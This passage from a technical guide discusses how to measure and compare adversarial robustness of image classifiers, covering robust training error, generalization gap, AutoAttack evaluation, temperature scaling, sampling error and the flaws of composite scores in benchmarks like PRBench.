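| Parallel convolutions | 265 million | 57.50% | 31.63% |
| Convolutions also arranged in a hierarchy | 262 million | 59.48% | 33.46% |
| Channel reweighting with an extra skip connection | 270 million | 60.48% | 33.88% |

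Block design made a difference of 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on CIFAR-100. Standard deviations across repeated runs were at most 0.4 points, so the differences are real. Capacity and training recipe hardly changed, so the experiment isolates the effect of architecture much better than comparing a ResNet with a transformer can.

Robustness depends on a network's shape as well as its size. For the same amount of computation, deep and narrow residual networks were more robust than wide and shallow ones.

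Results from ordinary training are a poor guide to these choices. Channel reweighting, which scales each of a layer's outputs, usually improves accuracy on clean images, but its standard form made adversarially trained networks less robust. It helped only after Huang and colleagues added the extra skip connection.

The best block can also depend on capacity. Basic blocks did better in small networks and plain bottleneck blocks in large ones, so the ranking of the two designs may reverse as network size changes.

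### Pretraining

Many developers fine-tune a network pretrained on a large dataset with their own images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 such networks, built on 19 architectures, across six small datasets of subjects such as aircraft, flowers and satellite images. The study fine-tuned each network with both ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255. It measured test accuracy on clean images, under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and on images with common corruptions such as blur or snow. Like Liu and colleagues, the study uses "robust generalization" to mean accuracy under unseen kinds of perturbation.

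ConvNeXt-base, a convolutional network, ranked first with TRADES training. Its accuracies over the six datasets and five kinds of test add up to 19.79 out of a possible 30, an average of 66%. The best configuration on each of the six datasets was also convolutional.

Several of the networks share an architecture or a pretraining method, which helps to separate their effects. ConvNeXt-tiny has about a third as many parameters as ConvNeXt-base. With the same pretraining data and loss, its average accuracy was 50%, so size accounts for about 16 points. Two other versions of ConvNeXt-tiny, pretrained on different selections of ImageNet data, averaged 52% and 55%, so pretraining changed the average by up to five points when the architecture and loss were held fixed.

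Differences between architectures can be smaller than that. CoAtNet-2, a hybrid of convolution and attention, averaged 63%, three points below ConvNeXt-base, which is in the same size class. But CoAtNet-2's pretraining used a different selection of ImageNet classes, so this comparison can't show that the convolutional design is better.

The choice of training loss can also favor one family of architectures. Convolutional and hybrid networks did better with TRADES than with ordinary adversarial training, while attention-based networks did about equally well with both. A study that used only ordinary adversarial training would have underestimated the convolutional networks.

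The amount of fine-tuning changes the ranking again. After five epochs, the top three configurations started from networks already adversarially trained on ImageNet, but after 50 epochs the best configuration of that kind ranked ninth. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tuned the settings for each configuration separately, which makes its comparisons more useful to developers than those that use a single fixed recipe. But it allotted tuning by computing time rather than by number of trials, so it tried fewer settings for the networks that were slowest to train.

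### Training length and stopping time

Training from scratch raises the same problem, because robust overfitting can begin at different epochs in different networks. Luo and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 100 epochs and reduced the learning rate at epochs 80 and 90, but they don't state how they chose which epoch to evaluate. In the run by Wu, Xia and Wang, the gap grew by 34 points after the best epoch. If WRN-28-10 begins to overfit sooner than VGG-16, some of the 5.9-point difference between their MART gaps comes from the stopping time rather than the architecture.

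Liu and colleagues checked for this by recording training and test accuracy every ten epochs, and they report no robust overfitting in their networks.

Training length is a larger problem in a recent comparison of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, or KANs. These networks learn the shape of the function on each connection instead of using a fixed activation function such as ReLU. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *KAN-Robust-Bench*, compared three image classifiers of this type, two of which also contain convolutional layers. The table gives accuracies after adversarial training, averaged over five runs:

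| Network | Epochs | CIFAR-10, one-step attack, ε = 0.09 | CIFAR-10, PGD-50, ε = 8/255 | SVHN, PGD-50, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAN-Mixers | 50 | 39.90% | 41.38% | 68.90% |
| KANICE | 200 | 56.22% | 37.99% | 51.00% |
| PoolKANNeXt | 30 | 45.56% | 54.61% | 63.03% |

KANICE ranks first on CIFAR-10 under the one-step attack and last under PGD. The one-step attack's budget of 0.09 is about 23 pixel levels, nearly three times the PGD budget. If both budgets use the same pixel scale, an attacker with the larger budget could make every change that PGD found, so KANICE's true accuracy at 0.09 can't exceed its 37.99% under PGD. In that case, the one-step attack overstates KANICE's accuracy by at least 18 points. PGD gives the more credible order on CIFAR-10, but the order on SVHN is different, with KAN-Mixers ahead of PoolKANNeXt.

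Meymani and Razavi-Far also report certified accuracy from randomized smoothing, which labels an image by a majority vote over many noisy copies. They report an average certified ℓ2 radius of 1.18 for PoolKANNeXt on CIFAR-10. At their noise level, a radius that large requires the model to give the same label to all but a few in a million noisy copies. They used 64 copies per image, far too few to establish that, so the radius is an optimistic estimate and not a guarantee.

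The three networks also had different learning rates, and KANICE trained almost seven times as long as PoolKANNeXt. KANICE's poor accuracy under PGD could come from its architecture, its learning rate or robust overfitting during the extra epochs. The study doesn't report accuracy on attacked training images, which would help show whether KANICE overfitted them or never fitted them well.

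## How to combine the metrics in a comparison

Robust test accuracy under the strongest available attack should determine how networks rank, because it estimates the share of new images a network classifies correctly under attack, which is what users care about. Robust training error and the generalization gap help explain the ranking and suggest how to improve each network. The adversarial test loss adds information about confidence, which is useful to anyone who will use the probabilities as well as the label.

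Five vision transformers from *PRBench* show why the order matters. Zhang and colleagues adversarially trained them on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives their errors and gaps under PGD with 20 steps.

| Network | Parameters | AutoAttack accuracy | Robust training error | Gap | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | 307 million | 43.05% | 3.21% | 51.55 points | 54.76% |
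| DeiT-Tiny | 5 million | 42.71% | 46.12% | 7.31 points | 53.43% |
| ViT-Base | 86 million | 42.62% | 19.48% | 35.82 points | 55.30% |
| DeiT-Small | 22 million | 41.90% | 15.01% | 41.25 points | 56.26% |
| ViT-Small | 22 million | 38.49% | 19.87% | 39.58 points | 59.45% |

Under AutoAttack, the top three models are within half a percentage point of each other, which is effectively a tie on 10,000 test images. ViT-Small is clearly behind. Ranking by generalization gap would have put DeiT-Tiny far ahead and ViT-Large last.

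The tied networks fail for different reasons. ViT-Large classifies almost 97% of attacked training images correctly but fewer than half of attacked test images, so nearly all of its test error comes from the generalization gap. DeiT-Tiny gets 46% of attacked training images wrong, so most of its test error comes from poor fit to the training set.

The gap also indicated which networks would benefit most from a different training method. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same five networks with TRADES, AutoAttack accuracy rose by 3.7 to 4.6 points for the four with large gaps, but by only 1.0 point for DeiT-Tiny. Five networks are a small sample, but we would expect this pattern if TRADES mainly reduces overfitting.

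### Matching data, tuning and compute

Differences in pretraining are easy to overlook. In the same benchmark, the transformers started from pretrained parameters and the convolutional networks did not. With TRADES, ResNet-18 reached 48.99% accuracy under AutoAttack and the best transformer reached 46.95%, but these figures don't measure how the two designs would compare after training on the same data. Croce and colleagues mark every leaderboard network that used extra data, because such data clearly improve both clean and robust accuracy.

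Clean accuracy also needs a matched baseline. To isolate how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, Bunzel compares each robust network with a standard network of the same architecture. For ImageNet, the standard networks were trained with the original recipe, not a later, improved one. Comparing a robust network with the best published clean accuracy would mix the effect of adversarial training with the effect of architecture.

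Differences in training recipes can directly affect the gap. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) stopped training its convolutional networks based on their loss on clean validation images, but always trained its vision transformers for 300 epochs. Robust overfitting, which clean validation loss may not reveal, could therefore have lasted much longer in one family than in the other.

It is hard to give every method the same freedom to tune when some have more settings than others. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* fixes the weight of the TRADES penalty at 1, on the grounds that ordinary adversarial training has no such weight and tuning it would give TRADES an unfair advantage. But a fixed weight can put TRADES at a disadvantage if the value is a bad one, and many other studies use 6. A fairer rule might be to allow the same number of tuning trials for each method, across whichever settings it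 has.

The comparison should also include how much computing each network needed. In the five-transformer comparison, ViT-Large and DeiT-Tiny reached practically the same robust accuracy, but ViT-Large took 950 seconds per epoch and DeiT-Tiny took 120. Counting only the final runs can leave out most of the computing. The project behind *A Guide to Robust Generalization* used about seven GPU-years (years of computing on one graphics processor), and about six of them went into prototypes, early results and experiments that removed one component at a time.

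### Choosing the checkpoint

Each network should have its own stopping epoch, chosen by the same rule for all networks. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) tunes each model's settings separately and keeps the version with the highest accuracy on 1,024 validation images attacked with 20-step PGD.

The attack should be rerun at every checkpoint. Perturbations computed against the network at epoch 50 may not fool it at epoch 100, even if new ones would, so reusing them can make later checkpoints look more robust than they are.

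Picking the wrong one of two similar epochs lowers robust accuracy only slightly, but it can affect the gap more, since training error often falls quickly around the best epoch. Evaluators should therefore report the chosen epoch and, if possible, the training and validation curves around it.

### Attacking the training and test images

Once the checkpoints are fixed, the measurements take five steps:

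1. **Switch to evaluation mode.** This turns off dropout and makes batch normalization, a layer that rescales its inputs, use stored averages. In training mode, the label of one image can depend on which other images are in the batch.
2. **Load the original training images.** They should have no random crops, flips or other augmentation. The training error that a program logs during an epoch is no substitute, because it usually comes from augmented images and from parameters that were still changing.
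3. **Run the same attack on both sets.** The norm, budget, number of steps, step size and number of restarts should all match.
4. **Run AutoAttack on the test images.** If computing time allows, run it on a random sample of the training images as well.
5. **Save the result for every image.** The record should include whether the network resisted each attack and the highest loss found.

The attack budget must apply to the original pixel values. Many programs rescale images before passing them to the network, by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 and the attack perturbs the rescaled values, a budget of 8/255 changes the original pixels by at most 2/255. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* avoids this problem by making the rescaling part of the network.

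A matching attack is of little use if it is weak. One *PRBench* network was trained mainly on the most damaging of 20 random changes to each image. Under PGD-20, it classified 33.45% of test images correctly and had a gap of only 1.13 points, but AutoAttack fooled it on every test image. Zhang and colleagues count small gaps as an advantage of this kind of training. For robustness to worst-case attacks, however, this small gap shows only that PGD-20 failed about equally often on training and test images.

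For each network, the comparison should then report:

- clean test accuracy
- robust training error, robust test error and the gap, all under the same attack
- robust test accuracy under AutoAttack, if the gap comes from a different attack
- adversarial test loss, before and after temperature scaling

If another attack reduces a network's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the ranking should use the lower accuracy. Croce and colleagues follow this rule on their leaderboard, which has a separate column for the lowest accuracy found by any evaluation.

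### Test loss before and after temperature scaling

Because the scale of the logits affects loss without changing any label, raw losses are hard to compare. Temperature scaling removes much of this effect. As *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes it, the method fits a single number $T$ by minimizing the cross-entropy of the rescaled logits:

$$\min_{T>0}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\big[\mathrm{softmax}(z_i/T)\big]_{y_i}$$

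Here $z_i$ is the list of logits for image $i$, and $y_i$ is its correct label. For adversarial loss, the images should be attacked validation images, so that the fit doesn't use the test set.

With ten classes, the scaled loss should rarely be much above 2.30, the loss when every class gets equal probability. The adversarial test loss of 3.91 for Stutz and colleagues' baseline network would therefore drop by about 1.6 or more. That drop measures how much of the loss came from overconfidence. The remaining loss depends on how many attacked images the network gets wrong and on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

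Temperature scaling should come after the attack because extreme temperatures can disrupt an attacker's search, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) points out. The scaled loss is still a lower bound on the worst-case loss, since a search aimed at the scaled loss might find images with a higher loss.

Temperature scaling doesn't always make the probabilities more trustworthy. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) measures the average difference between confidence and accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. For a Wide ResNet trained with cross-entropy, scaling reduced this difference from 2.15 to 0.93 percentage points and left accuracy at 95.52%. For the same architecture trained with a squared-error loss, scaling increased it from 0.92 to 1.88 points. The loss belongs in the report both before and after scaling,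 because the first value describes the unmodified network and the second describes what a simple correction could achieve.

### Sampling error and repeated training

An error rate $E$ measured on $n$ random images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{E(1-E)}{n}}$$

For an error of 50%, the 95% margin is about ±1 point on 10,000 images and ±3.1 points on 1,000. The gap combines two measurements:

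$$\mathrm{SE}(g) = \sqrt{\frac{E_{\text{test}}(1-E_{\text{test}})}{n_{\text{test}}} + \frac{E_{\text{train}}(1-E_{\text{train}})}{n_{\text{train}}}}$$

With a test error of 50%, a training error of 25% and 10,000 images from each set, the margin is about ±1.3 points. If the evaluator attacks every training image, the second term is zero because the training error is no longer estimated from a sample.

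Small test sets can make small gaps meaningless. *PRBench* includes a 50-class subset of ImageNet with only 2,500 test images. On this subset, one network has a robust test error of 69% and a gap of 2.3 points. The margin of error is about ±1.8 points, so the true gap could plausibly be 1 point or 4.

Two networks tested on the same images can be compared more precisely than these margins suggest, because many images are easy or hard for both. If exactly one of the two networks is wrong on a share $d$ of the images, and their error rates differ by $\Delta$, the difference has a standard error of

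$$\sqrt{\frac{d - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

With 10,000 images and $d$ = 20%, the margin is about ±0.9 points. Treating the two errors as independent would widen it to ±1.4 points, enough to hide a real difference of one point, so the record for each image is worth saving.

None of these formulas accounts for the randomness of training. Training again with a different random seed gives a different network, which may be more or less robust. If robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.4 points between runs (the largest value in Huang and colleagues' repeated runs), the average of three runs has a 95% margin of about ±1.0 point and the average of five about ±0.5. Claims about an architecture therefore need several training runs, unlike claims about one trained network.

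### More than one budget

A ranking at 8/255 may not hold at other budgets. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 reported results for only one budget. They recommend plotting a robustness curve, which shows robust error against the budget.

Comparing two classifiers at a single perturbation budget can be misleading, because their ranking may reverse at another budget. For example, suppose both classifiers label every clean point correctly. At a budget of ε, the first has a robust error of 50% and the second has 0%. At 2ε, the first still has 50%, but the second has 100%.

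The error curves of their CIFAR-10 networks also cross. By a budget of 4/255, the adversarially trained network had lost its lead, with an error of 68% compared with 57% for the network trained with a different robust loss. The curve can also show that a network has adapted to one budget. On MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, the slope of the curve changed at about the budget used in training, which could mean that training had pushed the decision boundary just beyond that distance.

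A curve also lets you check the attack with no extra runs. True robust error can't fall as the budget grows, so if the measured error falls, the attack has missed some adversarial examples.

When two curves cross, the ranking depends on how large a change the attacker can realistically make, so the evaluator should give the ranking on each side of the crossing.

### Adding the gap to the test error

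Some teams will want a single number, and an obvious candidate is robust test error plus a penalty on the gap:

$$\text{score} = E_{\text{test}} + \lambda g$$

A lower score is better, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose network A has a robust training error of 30% and a gap of 15 points, while network B has 45% and 3 points. Their robust test errors are 45% and 48%, so A is more robust. Their scores are $45 + 15\lambda$ and $48 + 3\lambda$. B gets the better score whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.25, although it fails on three more attacked images in every hundred. At $\lambda = 1$, for example, A scores 60 and B scores 51.

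The score goes wrong because test error already contains the gap. Writing it out gives

$$\text{score} = E_{\text{train}} + (1+\lambda)\,g$$

At $\lambda = 1$, a percentage point of generalization gap counts twice as much as a percentage point of training error, even though either one gives users one more failure per hundred attacked images.

A very small $\lambda$ would act only as a tiebreaker, but even that is hard to justify. When two networks have the same test error, the one with the smaller gap has the higher training error. A team about to collect more data might prefer the network with the larger gap, since its test error may fall further with the new data.

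### The composite score in PRBench

Zhang and colleagues use a broader composite to compare 13 training methods over 229 networks. The gap, which they call generalization error, accounts for two of the score's seven parts:

- clean accuracy
- accuracy under PGD-20
- two measures of robustness to random noise
- the gap under PGD-20
- the gap under random noise
- training time

They rescale each part so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, then add the parts with equal weights.

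A reasonable argument for a score like this is that a team has to choose one method, and will weigh accuracy against cost whether or not it writes the weights down. Explicit weights let other people check and change them. Zhang and colleagues also try unequal weights, noting that a safety-critical system might put more weight on robustness to attack and a consumer product more on clean accuracy. With equal weights, adversarial training methods score highest over all datasets and architectures combined.

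The gap still causes problems in individual comparisons. The last column of the table below gives scores from the equal-weight formula, which was applied to the ten methods tested with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table shows seven of them. KL-PGD uses attacks that maximize the change in the output probabilities. AT-PR searches for attacks surrounded by a large region of other adversarial examples.

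| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy | Gap, PGD-20 | Composite, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PGD | 44.77% | 14.57 points | 5.44 |
| MART | 46.94% | 17.40 points | 5.14 |
| Random noise | 0.00% | 0.04 points | 5.01 |
| TRADES | 48.99% | 16.12 points | 4.86 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.34% | 25.02 points | 4.38 |
| Undefended | 0.00% | 0.00 points | 4.00 |
| AT-PR | 44.01% | 27.43 points | 3.45 |

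The network trained with random noise ranks above those trained with TRADES and ordinary adversarial training, although it misclassifies every image under AutoAttack. It gets almost the maximum score for its PGD-20 gap because it misclassifies nearly all attacked images in both the training and test sets. The undefended network gets the maximum score for both gaps.

Rescaling creates another problem, because each score depends on which other methods are in the comparison. AT-PR has the largest gaps and the longest training time, so it sets the zero point for three of the seven parts. Without AT-PR, random noise scores 5.00 and MART 4.86, which reverses their order even though neither network has changed.

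A single score works better if its weights describe how people will use the network. If an attacker alters a share $q$ of the images, the expected error is

$$(1-q)\times\text{clean error} + q\times\text{robust error}$$

KL-PGD has a clean accuracy of 87.55% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 44.77%. Clean logit pairing, another method in the benchmark, has 81.47% and 49.05%. KL-PGD has a lower expected error than clean logit pairing if fewer than about 59% of images are attacked, and a higher one if more are. The generalization gap is not part of the expected error because users never ask the network to classify its training images.

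### Reading training error and gap together

The gap is a better guide to what to change when read together with the robust training error. In the table below, "high" and "low" are relative to other networks on the same dataset with the same attack. The examples are all adversarially trained networks from Zhang and colleagues, measured with PGD-20. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 small training images in 200 classes.

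Each diagnosis still needs a test. A high training error can also mean that the perturbation budget is large enough to change what some images show, and a larger network won't fix that. When both numbers are high, adding data alone may raise the training error further, so it makes sense to enlarge the network at the same time.

| Robust training error | Gap | Diagnosis | Example | What to try next |
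|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Small | Underfitting | DeiT-Tiny on CIFAR-10: 46.1% and 7.3 points | A larger network, weaker regularization, a retuned learning rate or a smoother activation function |
| Low | Large | Memorization | ViT-Large on CIFAR-10: 3.2% and 51.6 points | More real or generated images, earlier stopping, weight perturbation or TRADES |
| High | Large | Both | ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet: 51.8% and 28.2 points | More data together with a larger network |
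| Low | Small | Neither | A small convolutional network on MNIST: 2.9% and 2.5 points | Stronger attacks, then larger budgets and other norms |
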